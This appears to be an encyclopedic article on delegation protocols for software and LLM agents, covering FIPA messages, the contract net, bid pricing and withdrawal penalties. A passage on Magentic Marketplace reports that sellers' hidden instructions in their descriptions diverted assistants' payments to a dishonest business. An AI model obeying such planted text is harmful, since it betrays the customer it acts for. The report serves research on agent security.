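# Delegation and Deference Protocols in Multi-Agent Systems

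## What delegation and deference protocols specify

Delegation and deference protocols are the rules for how agents hand tasks to one another and hand decisions back. In this field, an agent is anything that chooses its own actions in carrying out a task, and is usually a computer program. Its principal is the person, organisation or other agent on whose behalf it acts. A principal delegates by giving an agent a task and some authority to carry it out. An agent defers by leaving a decision to its principal, or by following the principal's decision over its own. For example, a company delegates when it lets an assistant book meeting rooms on its account. The assistant defers if it finds that the only free room costs double and asks before paying.

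Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, argue that delegating a job means assigning responsibility and authority as well as splitting the job into parts. They normally exclude jobs simple enough for a subroutine. They borrow from economics the principal-agent problem, in which an agent whose motives differ from its principal's may withhold information or pursue its own ends. Agents can need rules even when their interests do not conflict. Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, assumed a network of machines entirely willing to help one another and still concluded that they needed a protocol, because each had only a partial view of the problem and might repeat or undo another's work.

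An interaction protocol specifies which messages the parties may send, in what order and with what effect. The effect is the hard part to specify, because delivering a "yes" intact does not determine what its sender is now obliged to do. Davis and Smith made the same distinction between protocols that move bits reliably and protocols that organise the work, and they treated the first kind as only a prerequisite for the second.

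Their paper belongs to distributed problem solving, the branch of artificial intelligence research from which the subject grew around 1980. Their system had no central controller. Each machine chose its own tasks, and the contract net, a procedure of announcements, bids and awards, matched tasks to machines. Later work on multi-agent systems included agents with different owners and goals, which increased the need for common standards. FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, began in Geneva in August 1996 as a non-profit body that wrote specifications so that agents from different makers could work together. It had 56 members by June 2002 and became a standards committee of the engineering association IEEE in June 2005, according to the University of Bologna's *Standardisation Activity* page, but its standards never won the commercial support that its founders had expected.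 The need for common standards arose again with LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and calls tools. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol through which agents from different vendors exchange tasks, and two months later it handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation. Tomašev and colleagues observe that many systems of LLM agents still run on ad hoc prompts.

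### A complete example: the FIPA Request protocol

FIPA's Request protocol is small and has two roles, an initiator that asks and a participant that answers. The *Request Interaction Protocol Specification* (FIPA, 2002) sets the order of the messages, and its companion, the *Communicative Act Library* (FIPA, 2002), defines what each one means. For example, a project leader's scheduling agent might ask a booking assistant to reserve a room for twelve people on Thursday at ten.

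The scheduling agent opens with a *request* that describes the action. It attaches a globally unique conversation identifier, which both sides must include in every later message so that the assistant can tell this booking from the others it is handling. The sender of a request should believe that the receiver would be the one to perform the action, and should not already believe that the receiver intends to perform it.

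If the assistant decides to refuse, it sends a *refuse* message that names the action and gives a reason, such as insufficient privilege or too little money in the account. The scheduling agent may then conclude that the assistant has not booked the room and considers the booking impossible for that reason. Strictly, *refuse* means that the assistant cannot act. There is no separate message for an assistant that could book the room but would rather not, so in practice it would have to use *refuse* as well.

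If the assistant accepts, it may send *agree*. FIPA defines the message by a formula, in which agent *i* agrees with agent *j* to perform an act under a condition φ:

⟨i, agree(j, ⟨i, act⟩, φ)⟩ ≡ ⟨i, inform(j, I<sub>i</sub> Done(⟨i, act⟩, φ))⟩

The expression beginning with I<sub>i</sub> means that *i* intends to perform the act once φ holds. On the right-hand side, therefore, *i* only informs *j* that it has this intention. The condition lets the assistant qualify its answer ("after I have dealt with the urgent bookings"), but the definition does not require it to keep the intention. The assistant may also skip *agree* if the job is quick enough to finish before the reply deadline.

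Once it has accepted, the assistant must send one of three closing messages. *Failure* means that the assistant tried to book the room when booking was feasible, that the room is not booked, and that the assistant no longer intends to book it. An assistant that plans to try again in an hour would therefore mislead the scheduling agent by sending this message. *Inform-done* reports only success, while *inform-result* also includes the outcome, such as the room number. Neither message proves that its report is true, but a receiver may infer that the sender believes it. Whether the receiver should believe it too depends on how far it trusts the sender to be sincere and reliable, and FIPA put insincere agents outside the scope of its specification.

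Two further messages can interrupt the sequence. Either side may answer *not-understood* at any point, which may end the whole exchange and void any commitments made in it. The scheduling agent, as initiator, may also send *cancel*, and the assistant replies either that the interaction is over or that the cancellation failed. *Cancel* is defined to mean only that the scheduling agent no longer wants the room. To halt a booking in progress, the scheduling agent has to request that the assistant stop, and the assistant may ignore that request. FIPA acknowledged that it had not addressed several practical matters, including the effects of cancelling an action, messages that cross in transit, abnormal endings and protocols that run inside other protocols. The Request protocol has no rule for who bears the cost if the assistant has already paid a deposit when the cancellation arrives.

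### Five questions for any protocol

As the room booking shows, every delegation and deference protocol must specify who may assign tasks, who may refuse them, when an agreement becomes binding, when the agent must check back with its principal, and how the arrangement ends.

The Request protocol has almost no rules about who may assign tasks. Any agent may act as initiator, and the participant checks the request and can refuse it for insufficient privilege. Whoever builds the booking assistant must therefore list the people and programs allowed to use it. A2A moves part of this check earlier. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file stating who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Authentication establishes who the caller is, but not whether that caller may spend the department's money.

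Both protocols let an agent refuse a request. A participant under the Request protocol may always decline, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for A2A, lists "rejected" as one of a task's four final states. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that an LLM agent may be reluctant to challenge, modify or reject a request, because of sycophancy (a tendency to please whoever is asking) and a bias towards following instructions. They want agents that can recognise when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough to justify challenging it or asking a human about it. A protocol that relies on participants to reject improper requests needs agents roughly like these.

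Neither FIPA's *agree* message nor A2A's task states clearly mark when an agreement becomes binding. In the booking, that could be when the assistant receives the request, agrees to it, starts work, or confirms the room. The *agree* message is optional and reports only an intention. FIPA's library comes closer to a promise with *request-when*, a standing request such as "book the large room as soon as somebody gives it up". An agent that accepts such a request is committed until the condition comes true, the requester cancels, or the agent decides it can no longer honour the commitment and withdraws by sending a single *refuse* message. For A2A, Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on tasks says that "submitted" means the agent has received and acknowledged the task, and "working" means the agent is processing it. Neither definition includes a promise to finish.

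The Request protocol obliges the assistant to report back at the end but gives it no way to pause in the middle. If the only available room costs double, the assistant can refuse, fail, pay, or open a second conversation to ask, which would nest one protocol inside another, a case FIPA left unaddressed. A2A provides a way to pause through its "input required" state, which marks a task as interrupted because the agent needs something more from the user. Version 1.0 also has a separate state for missing authentication, which the Agentic AI Foundation lists among the changes since 2025. The protocol leaves the designer or the principal to decide how large a price difference should make the agent ask.

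An A2A task ends in one of four states: completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The Request protocol reaches much the same outcomes through its messages. The caller learns from such a label that work has stopped, but very little about what remains. A cancelled booking, for example, may leave behind a held room, a charge on the account or an invitation already sent to twelve people. The caller also cannot inspect the other agent to find out, because A2A treats it as opaque. The caller sees the agent's card, a task number and the task's states, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan.

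### Explicit commitments, and three ways to lack one

An explicit commitment is a recorded promise by one agent to another, with rules for fulfilling, changing and cancelling it. A protocol lacks explicit commitments if it doesn't specify when a message becomes binding, if the agent keeps no lasting record of its promise, or if breaking the promise has no consequences.

These gaps are independent, and each needs a different repair. A booking assistant that answers "I'll see what I can do" may have promised something or nothing, and only a rule about which words count as a promise can settle it. Multi-agent researchers have developed a formal notation for writing such rules. Another assistant may agree clearly on Monday and restart on Wednesday with no trace of the agreement, so a record needs to be stored outside the agent. A conversation identifier helps only if somebody has stored the conversation,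 and Tomašev and colleagues count long-term memory among the open research problems for LLM agents. A third assistant may agree, remember that it agreed, and still give the room to someone else. The Request protocol has no penalty for this. Only a party with some power over the assistant or its owner can change that, by charging a penalty or by taking its business elsewhere.

Tomašev and colleagues propose to close all three gaps with smart contracts, which are agreements written as code that carries out their terms automatically. Each contract would state the required performance, how to verify it and an automatic penalty for breach. It would also protect the agent that takes the job, through compensation if the principal cancels and a right to renegotiate when outside events intervene. The design is meant for future markets of agents, and it depends on tasks whose results someone can check.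 For example, it is easy to check that an agent reserved a room, but not that it chose a pleasant one. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want delegators to keep splitting a job until every piece has a verifiable outcome.

### Enforced and instructed rules

A principal can impose a rule on an LLM agent by telling the model to follow it (an instructed rule) or by building it into the software through which the model must act (an enforced rule). For example, a principal can write a spending limit of 200 euros into the assistant's prompt, and the model will usually take it into account. If the payment system enforces the limit, it will decline any larger sum, whatever the model has concluded.

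Anthropic makes this distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or ask for confirmation each time. An ask rule creates an approval gate, where an action waits until an authorised party approves it. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first that matches, so a denial always overrides the other rules. Instructions in a prompt, or in the project file where users leave standing guidance, affect what the model attempts but not what the software permits. A deny rule that names a whole tool hides the tool from the model, while one that names a pattern, such as a command for deleting files, blocks only the matching calls. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a further layer below these permissions, in which the operating system limits access to files and the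 network. These limits hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

The distinction mattered less for the agents FIPA had in mind. A programmer typically wrote the protocol into those agents' code, and an agent sent *agree* or *refuse* because the code reached that line. In an LLM agent, the model generates the next message, and a protocol that exists only in the prompt is one of several influences on what it generates.

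Software can enforce a rule only by checking what it can observe, such as the name of a tool, the text of a command or the size of a payment, and a booking for a room in the wrong building would pass all of those checks. Software is also much better at preventing actions than at producing them. A payment system can stop the assistant from overspending, and a timer can mark an unanswered request as failed, but neither can make the assistant explain honestly why it found no room. Two of the five questions, who may give tasks and when the agent must stop for approval, are therefore suited to enforcement, at least where software can detect the trigger. Refusing a bad request and keeping a promise depend far more on the agent.

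## The contract net: announcing, bidding for and awarding tasks

An agent using FIPA's Request protocol already knows which agent to ask. Often an agent doesn't know, and it can use the contract net to find out. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, called this the connection problem, in which a machine with a task has to find a suitable idle machine and an idle machine has to find a suitable task. Machines in an earlier network, the Distributed Computing System, also made bids, but these stated only how much spare memory each machine had. Smith's protocol let machines exchange whatever information a task required.

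The manager is the machine with a task to give out, and the contractor is the machine that carries it out. The manager also monitors the work and processes the results. Each role applies only to a particular contract, so a machine can be a manager in one contract and a contractor in another at the same time. For example, a contractor may divide its task and put the pieces out to bid, becoming the manager of those pieces while remaining the contractor for the whole task. It can take on other work while it waits for the results.

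### Contract 22-3-1

Smith's example comes from a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its machines, which he calls nodes, can process signals but have no sensors, while others have sensors but little processing power. The task on offer is to collect sensor data and extract the useful features from it.

Node 25, a processing node, broadcasts an announcement for contract 22-3-1. The announcement has four slots:

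- The *task abstraction* describes the task briefly. Here it gives the type of task ("signal") and node 25's position.
- The *eligibility specification* lists what a bidder must have: a sensor, and a position in area A.
- The *bid specification* lists what a bid must contain: the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.
- The *expiration time* is the deadline for bids, 17:30 on 28 February 1979.

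Every node that receives the announcement checks whether it is eligible, and ineligible nodes normally don't reply. An eligible node ranks the announcement against the others it has received. For this task it ranks them by the manager's distance, because a nearby manager is easier to communicate with. It waits in case a closer manager appears, then bids to the nearest one it has found just before that manager's deadline.

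Node 42 bids on node 25's task, giving its position and its three sensors, S1, S2 and T1. Node 25 ranks the bids by its own criteria, which favor a good spread of different sensor types across its area. It awards node 42 a contract, and the award message specifies that node 42 should use S1 and S2.

Smith calls this mutual selection. The sensor node chooses the nearest manager, and the manager chooses the set of sensors that best covers its area. Neither needs the other's selection criteria, whereas a central scheduler would have to hold both sets and keep them up to date.

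The manager can award a task as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid, without waiting for the deadline. The programmer defines "satisfactory" separately for each type of task. If the deadline passes without an award, the manager can take the best bid it has, announce the task again, or wait. It can also ask nodes to reply immediately and say whether they are busy, are ineligible or prefer other tasks. If nodes are busy, the manager can wait for them to finish, but if every node is ineligible, it has to relax its requirements. When the whole network is busy, the procedure can run in reverse, with idle nodes advertising themselves and managers sending them tasks.

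The contractor normally sends its results in a final report. If the manager wants results one at a time, the contractor sends an interim report with each one and suspends work until the manager tells it to continue. The manager can also end the contract early with a termination message.

### Where authority lies

A termination message ends the contract and all of its outstanding subcontracts. If node 42 had subcontracted some of the feature extraction to node 60, terminating node 25's contract with node 42 would also stop the work at node 60, even though node 25 had never dealt with that node. The manager has less control over how the work spreads, since the protocol lets a contractor subcontract without asking first or having its choice approved.

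A manager that already knows which node it wants can skip the bidding and send that node a directed award. Because the node never bid on the task, it may refuse, giving a reason such as being ineligible or lacking the procedures for that type of task.

In CNET, Smith's experimental implementation, bids are binding, so a node can't refuse a contract it wins. A node may have several bids outstanding and win more than one contract. It queues contracts in the order received, so an urgent task can end up behind a trivial one. Smith called these choices tentative, but he found drawbacks in the alternatives. Letting nodes refuse awards would add at least one message to every transaction. Limiting each node to one outstanding bid would leave it idle until the deadline, because CNET doesn't notify losing bidders.

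The contract net therefore has two of the three parts of an explicit commitment. A bid becomes binding when the manager accepts it, and both sides record the contract. The contractor's record names the manager, the task and any subcontracts, and the manager keeps a matching entry for each contract it has awarded. The third part, a penalty for failure, is missing. A manager that detects a failed contractor announces the task again, which is a reasonable remedy when all the machines are working on the same problem.

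### FIPA's version

FIPA made the contract net a standard in 2002 and described its version as a minor modification of the original. The manager sends a *call for proposals* specifying the task, any conditions and a deadline for replies. Each recipient answers with *refuse* or with *propose*, which includes its own conditions, such as a price or completion time. After the deadline, the manager compares the proposals and sends *accept-proposal* to one bidder, several or none, and *reject-proposal* to the others. An accepted bidder is committed to the task and reports the outcome with *inform-done*, *inform-result* or *failure*, as in the Request protocol.

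FIPA's main addition is that everyone should get an answer. A losing bidder is told that it has lost, so it can stop reserving time for the task. A recipient that doesn't want the task has to say so, so the manager doesn't have to guess what silence means. FIPA is also stricter about time. Its manager evaluates proposals after the deadline and automatically rejects late ones. Smith's manager could award a task early, and Smith thought that late bids would at worst lead to a less suitable choice of contractor.

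The manager has less authority in FIPA's version of the contract net than in Smith's. Smith's manager can send a termination message that stops the contractor and all the subcontractors below it. With FIPA's *cancel* message, the manager only requests an ending acceptable to both sides, and the protocol has no rule for subcontracts. FIPA's standard exchange also has no interim reports.

A related FIPA protocol, the iterated contract net, allows several rounds of bidding. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, includes a component called *ContractNetInitiator* that runs the manager's side of both versions. The programmer still supplies the code that handles the replies and picks the winner.

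### Calculating a bid from marginal cost

Neither version has a general rule for what a bidder should charge or how a manager should compare prices. Sandholm (1993) supplied one in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations*. His system, TRACONET, let the dispatch centres of different trucking operations trade deliveries. Each centre's agent planned its own routes, then looked for deliveries another centre could make more cheaply.

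An agent values a delivery by how much it changes the cost of its routes. Let *f(T)* be the cost of the best routes for a set of deliveries *T*. For an agent that now has the set *T*, the cost of adding a further set *D*, and the saving from removing a set *D* that it already has, are:

c<sub>add</sub>(D) = f(T ∪ D) − f(T)

c<sub>rem</sub>(D) = f(T) − f(T − D)

Suppose depot A would save 30 by dropping a delivery. It announces the delivery with a maximum price of 30. The delivery would add 18 to depot B's route costs and 25 to depot C's. Both amounts are below 30, so both depots bid, and B wins with 18. Total route costs fall by 12, whereas giving the delivery to C would have saved 5.

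In Sandholm's experiment, the price was halfway between the manager's maximum and the winning bid. In this example the price is 24, so A and B each gain 6. Sandholm thought that paying the winner what it bid would be closer to real competition, and A would then keep the whole gain of 12. Under either rule, the depots can trade without showing each other their routes or customers, so rivals can use the method.

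The calculation becomes harder when an agent has several bids outstanding. B's figure of 18 may depend on a truck that is passing nearby with spare room. If B has also bid for a load that would fill the truck, the delivery might cost it 40. B could price for the worst case, which is safe but slow to compute. Sandholm's agents instead assumed that none of their other bids would succeed. Because bids were binding, an agent sometimes had to take a delivery at a loss. When Sandholm limited each agent to one announcement and one bid at a time, every agent's costs fell steadily, but the agents needed more rounds of negotiation to get the same savings. He also added messages to losing bidders, as FIPA later did, so that agents would know sooner which bids they might still have to honour.

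Trading one delivery at a time can also miss savings. If two parcels are going to the same remote village, removing one saves almost nothing because the truck still has to make the trip, but removing both saves the whole trip. TRACONET could therefore group deliveries and announce them as a set. Sandholm tested the system on a week of real delivery data from five centres in Finland, three owned by one company and two by another, and reported considerable savings in total transport costs.

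Sandholm's agents bid the costs they had calculated, but his pricing rule gave them a reason to overstate those costs. If B claimed a cost of 24, it would still beat C, the halfway price would rise to 27, and B's profit would go from 6 to 9. A second-price auction removes this incentive by paying the winner the lowest losing bid, which is 25 here whatever B claims. B then has a reason to report its cost honestly, provided it knows that cost.

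### Language models as bidders

A depot can calculate its costs with a routing program, but an LLM agent usually has to estimate whether it will succeed and how much text it will have to process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts Smith's protocol for such agents and has them state in their bids an estimated completion time, a confidence level and the resources they need.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested whether language models can supply such numbers. They gave six models 93 real software-repair tasks and asked each model to predict, before attempting a task, its probability of success and how many tokens it would use. (Tokens are the units of text by which model providers charge.) They then compared the forecasts with actual runs.

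The six models solved between 75% and 81% of tasks, but their average forecasts of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both solved 80.6%, though Gemini had predicted 92.9% and GPT-5.2 had predicted 63.2%. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast better than a guess based on the average success rate. All six models underestimated their token use. Gemini predicted about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

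To see what these errors would do in an auction, Fradkin and Krishnan turned each forecast into a break-even bid. With *p* as the forecast probability of success and a penalty of $2 for failure, the bid was:

b = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

At this price the expected payment just covers the token cost and the expected penalty. Without the small token cost, Gemini's average forecast gives a bid of about $0.15 and GPT-5.2's gives about $1.16. Each simulated auction had one bidder, which won if its bid was below a randomly drawn limit between $0 and $1. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although they had solved the same share of the tasks. GPT-5.2 earned about $0.006 per task, but could have earned $0.385 if it had correctly predicted which tasks it would solve.

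Fradkin and Krishnan then gave the models their results on the other tasks. The forecasts improved, with one measure of calibration error falling from 0.107 to 0.062, but average profit barely changed, going from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. A track record can correct a model's general overconfidence without improving its predictions of which tasks it will fail, and an auction depends on those predictions. According to Fradkin and Krishnan's model of such markets, bidding helps when the bidder has information about its fit with the task that the principal lacks. Otherwise the principal could assign tasks by a fixed rule instead.

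Some of the underconfidence may come from models not knowing what tools they would have. The prompt for the forecasts described only the task and its acceptance tests, but in the runs that produced the success rates, the models could use a command line, run tests and revise their work. The experiment also measured only the accuracy of the models' forecasts. Software computed the bids from those forecasts, so no model had an opportunity to inflate its price.

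*Agora* (2026) also calculates each agent's bid in software instead of leaving it to the agent. The software asks each agent for its confidence, adjusts the answer for calibration, and lowers the resulting score according to the agent's price and speed. It compresses differences at the top of the confidence scale, so the gap between 95% and 99% matters less than the gap between 50% and 60%. The procedure needs one query for every pairing of a task with an eligible agent, so 20 tasks and 10 agents, all eligible, require 200 queries before any work begins. Smith's eligibility slot is useful here for the reason he gave in 1980, that it rules out hopeless bidders before they use any resources.

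### Language models as managers

A manager has to compare bids, but language models often failed to do so in the best-known test of them in that role. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives order proposals and pays for the one it wants. This is close to a contract net with the assistant as manager, though the market sets no common deadline for proposals. The businesses were fictional restaurants and home-improvement contractors, and the larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

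Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Third proposals almost never won. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the effect was smaller in at least one case. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of about 4.5. Although the leading models favoured offers that arrived first, they showed almost no preference for the business listed first in the search results in a separate test with three identical businesses.

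Taking the first acceptable offer can be reasonable, since it saves time when the offers are much alike, and Smith's managers could do it too. But Smith's programmer decided what counted as satisfactory, while these assistants had instructions to find the cheapest offer that met all the customer's requirements. In a market of such assistants, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its offer.

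FIPA's deadline rule suggests a remedy. Software could hold all proposals until the deadline and then present them together in random order. The model could no longer choose by arrival time, although it might still favour whichever proposal it read first. Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, consumer welfare (the value customers got from their orders minus what they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads an assistant to contact more unsuitable businesses, which makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini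 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. These findings are about models from 2025, but they bear on how widely a manager should announce a task, because a broadcast reaches more good contractors but also produces more bids to sort through.

### What the protocol leaves unspecified

The contract net does not check whether bids are honest. In Smith's example, node 42 determines its own eligibility, and node 25 accepts what it reports about its sensors. This was reasonable when one designer had programmed every node. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) finds the same gap in current agent protocols, which do not adequately separate what an agent claims about its abilities from what others have confirmed. In the Magentic market, Bansal and colleagues had businesses add false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5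 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden instructions often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business.

The protocol also does not require anyone to check the work. When a final report arrives in CNET, the default procedure stores the result with the contract, and the programmer must add any test of its quality.

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, studied a market in which the manager both judges the work and pays for it. The market has 25 LLM agents built on five models, and every agent can be both manager and contractor, as in Smith's network. Contractors submit sealed bids with a price and a plan. The winner is guaranteed half its price, and the manager inspects the work and decides how much of the other half to pay. The tasks come from standard benchmarks, so the researchers can score the work objectively, but the manager doesn't see the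 score before it pays. Liu and colleagues found that the market produced useful work at a profit, but disagreements over payment persisted. A manager can underpay for good work by mistake or to save money, and the contractor can't easily tell which. Each agent's payment history is on record, so a contractor can at least avoid a manager that often underpays.

No step in the contract net requires an agent to consult a human. In Smith's system, people write in advance the procedures for ranking announcements, choosing bids and accepting reports. A node can then commit itself, award contracts to others and cancel their work without asking anyone. Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions, with the agent assisting the person who decides. The award would be a natural point for human approval, since the manager has the bids but has not yet committed to any.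 The approver would still be relying on the bidders' own claims unless somebody had checked them first.

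## When a bid binds and what withdrawal costs

Because bids are binding in Smith's experimental contract net, an agent with several bids outstanding has to decide how much capacity to reserve before it knows which will win. Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001) describe this dilemma in *The eager bidder problem*. An agent that reserves resources early may turn away other work and then lose the bid, while one that reserves them late may win more tasks than it can carry out.

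Suppose a contractor can do only one task and has sent five bids, each with an independent 20% chance of winning. It will win one task on average, but all five bids fail with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, and exactly one succeeds with probability 5 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. In the remaining 26% of cases, the contractor wins two or more tasks and has to back out of all but one. It could instead send a single bid and reserve its capacity for that task. It would then never overcommit, but it would be idle 80% of the time.

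This caution also leaves tasks undone. Schillo, Fischer and Knabe (2001), in *The Contract-Net with Confirmation Protocol*, consider 100 managers with one task each and 100 contractors that can each take one task. If every contractor sends one bid, its chance of winning is about 0.64. If contractors choose managers at random, any given manager gets no bid with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, while others get several and can use only one. More than a third of the contractors stay idle, and the same number of tasks go undone.

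### Overbooking

A contractor can deliberately bid for more work than it can do, as airlines sell more seats than they have. How far it should go depends on what a broken promise costs. Let *v* be the gain from a completed task and *c* the cost of letting a manager down. If the contractor in the example has already sent *k* bids, one more winning bid is useful only if all the others fail, which happens with probability 0.8<sup>k</sup>. Otherwise it adds a promise that the contractor can't keep. Another bid is therefore worth sending if:

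0.8<sup>k</sup> × v > (1 − 0.8<sup>k</sup>) × c

A contractor should send four bids if breaking a promise costs it as much as a task earns, and eleven if it costs a tenth as much. If breaking a promise costs nothing, the contractor should bid on everything, so a bid gives a manager very little reason to count on the bidder.

The calculation also needs an estimate of the chance of winning. Schillo and colleagues object that such statistical methods depend on data gathered over a long period and still allow some overbooking. In their report on the eager bidder problem, they compare several strategies, including a statistical one of their own, and conclude that none is best in every setting.

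### Moving the moment of commitment

The contract net with confirmation lets contractors bid without reserving anything. It adds a step between the bid and the award:

1. The manager sends a call for proposals. Contractors answer with a proposal or a refusal, and a proposal doesn't bind them.
2. When everyone has replied or the deadline has passed, the manager sorts the proposals and sends a *request* to the best bidder, asking it to confirm that it can do the task.
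3. The bidder answers *agree*, which binds it, or *refuse*. If it refuses, or misses a second deadline, the manager asks the next-best bidder.
4. Once a bidder agrees, the manager sends it *accept-proposal* and sends *reject-proposal* to the others, except those that have already refused.
5. The contractor does the work and reports the result or a failure, as in the ordinary contract net.

The contractor with five bids can now agree to the first request it receives and refuse any later ones, so it never has to break a promise. Its chance of staying idle is at most 33%, and may be lower because managers whose preferred bidders refuse will ask the next bidder on their lists. It may still accept a poor task just before a better request arrives, since it has to answer each request before the second deadline.

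Schillo and colleagues calculate that, in the best case, the protocol needs only two more messages than the contract net, a request and a reply. In the worst case, the manager asks all *n* bidders and finds that none can do the task, which adds 2*n* messages. With ten bidders, the protocol adds between 2 and 20 messages, but only one contractor has to reserve resources instead of ten. The protocol also takes longer, because the manager asks the bidders one after another and may have to wait until the deadline for each one that doesn't reply. Schillo and colleagues support the protocol with analysis but did not test it in experiments.

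The saving grows when contractors subcontract. If ten contractors each ask ten subcontractors for bids before making their own, the ordinary contract net can tie up a hundred subcontractors for one task. Confirmation avoids this but causes a different problem. Suppose a building firm bids 40 for a job, based on using its cheapest crew, and a rival bids 60. By the time the manager asks the firm to confirm, that crew is busy. The firm has another crew that would do the job for 45, but it can only answer *agree* or *refuse*, so the job goes to the rival at 60.

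For groups like this, Schillo and colleagues add a third answer, a second proposal. The firm reserves its other crew and makes a binding offer of 45. The manager compares this offer with the remaining bids and may reject it, in which case the firm releases the crew. A contractor may therefore commit itself and still not get the work, which cannot happen in the simpler version. In return, the manager finds the cheapest available crew even when that crew works for a firm whose first offer fell through.

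Aknine, Pinson and Shakun (2004), in *An Extended Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocol*, split both the bid and the acceptance into a provisional step and a definitive one. A contractor sends a provisional bid, the manager provisionally accepts it, the contractor confirms with a definitive bid, and the manager replies with a definitive acceptance. The manager and the winner exchange four messages instead of the contract net's two. After a provisional acceptance, the contractor knows it is likely to get the task but can still withdraw, so it can negotiate with several managers at once and choose among them before it is bound. The manager has to keep other bidders available until the contractor confirms, since its provisional winner may prefer another task.

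Some tasks begin long after the manager assigns them, and the best contractor may change before then. For example, a vehicle assigned to a distant pickup may be further from it than one that has just become free. *DynCNET* extends the contract net for such tasks by letting agents revise an assignment as circumstances change, including when agents join or leave. This flexibility suits a fleet with one owner, but an independent contractor that has turned down other work would want compensation if the manager reassigned its task.

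### Paying to leave

Confirmation and provisional bidding protect a contractor until it makes its final promise. They don't help if its truck breaks down the next day or someone offers it a much better job. *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1996) proposed letting either party leave a contract by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) analyzed the idea more fully.

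A leveled commitment contract specifies the task, the price, and separate withdrawal penalties for the manager and the contractor. Very high penalties make the contract binding in practice, and zero penalties let either side withdraw freely. Either party can leave by paying its penalty, without negotiating or giving a reason, and both are then released from the task and the price.

The parties could instead write a contingency contract, whose terms change if certain events occur. For example, the contractor might owe nothing if its truck breaks down. But Sandholm and Lesser point out that the parties may not foresee every relevant event, and that the number of combinations of events soon becomes unmanageable. Sometimes only one party can observe the event, and that party may lie about it. With a penalty for withdrawal, the manager doesn't need to know whether the truck broke down. The contractor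 knows, and can decide whether withdrawing is worth the penalty.

Letting agents pay a penalty to leave a contract is another answer to the eager bidder problem. An agent can make low-penalty offers to several parties, then pay to leave all but one of the resulting contracts. It can also bid on a rough estimate of its costs and work out the exact figure only if it wins. Sandholm's delivery agents sometimes had to honour a winning bid at a loss. With this option, they could have left the contract whenever the penalty was smaller than the loss.

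### One party with an outside offer

Suppose a contractor gains 30 from a deal and the manager gains 50. After they sign, the contractor receives an outside offer worth *x*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, that needs the same resources. If the contractor leaves, the manager falls back on an alternative worth 40. Let *p* be the contractor's penalty for leaving.

The contractor leaves if *x* − *p* is more than 30, which has a probability of (70 − *p*)/100 for penalties up to 70. In those cases *x* averages (130 + *p*)/2, so the contractor ends up on average (70 − *p*)/2 better off than if it had stayed. The manager receives 40 + *p* instead of 50, a change of *p* − 10. Multiplying each change by the probability of leaving gives their expected gains:

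Contractor: 30 + (70 − p)<sup>2</sup> / 200

Manager: 50 + (70 − p)(p − 10) / 100

| Rule | Contractor leaves if *x* is above | Chance of leaving | Contractor's gain | Manager's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal barred | never | 0% | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Free withdrawal | 30 | 70% | 54.5 | 43 | 97.5 |
| Penalty of 10 | 40 | 60% | 48 | 50 | 98 |
| Penalty of 20 | 50 | 50% | 42.5 | 55 | 97.5 |

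A ban on withdrawal is the worst rule for the two parties together, because the contractor has to turn down even an offer of 100. Free withdrawal is too permissive, because the contractor leaves for an offer of 35, which gains it 5 but costs the manager 10.

A penalty of 10 exactly covers the manager's loss, so the contractor leaves only when it gains more than the manager loses. This gives the highest total, but the contractor receives the whole improvement over a binding contract. With a penalty of 20, both parties do better than under a binding contract, and the manager gains when the contractor leaves. The total is slightly lower than with a penalty of 10 because the contractor now turns down offers between 40 and 50 that would raise the total.

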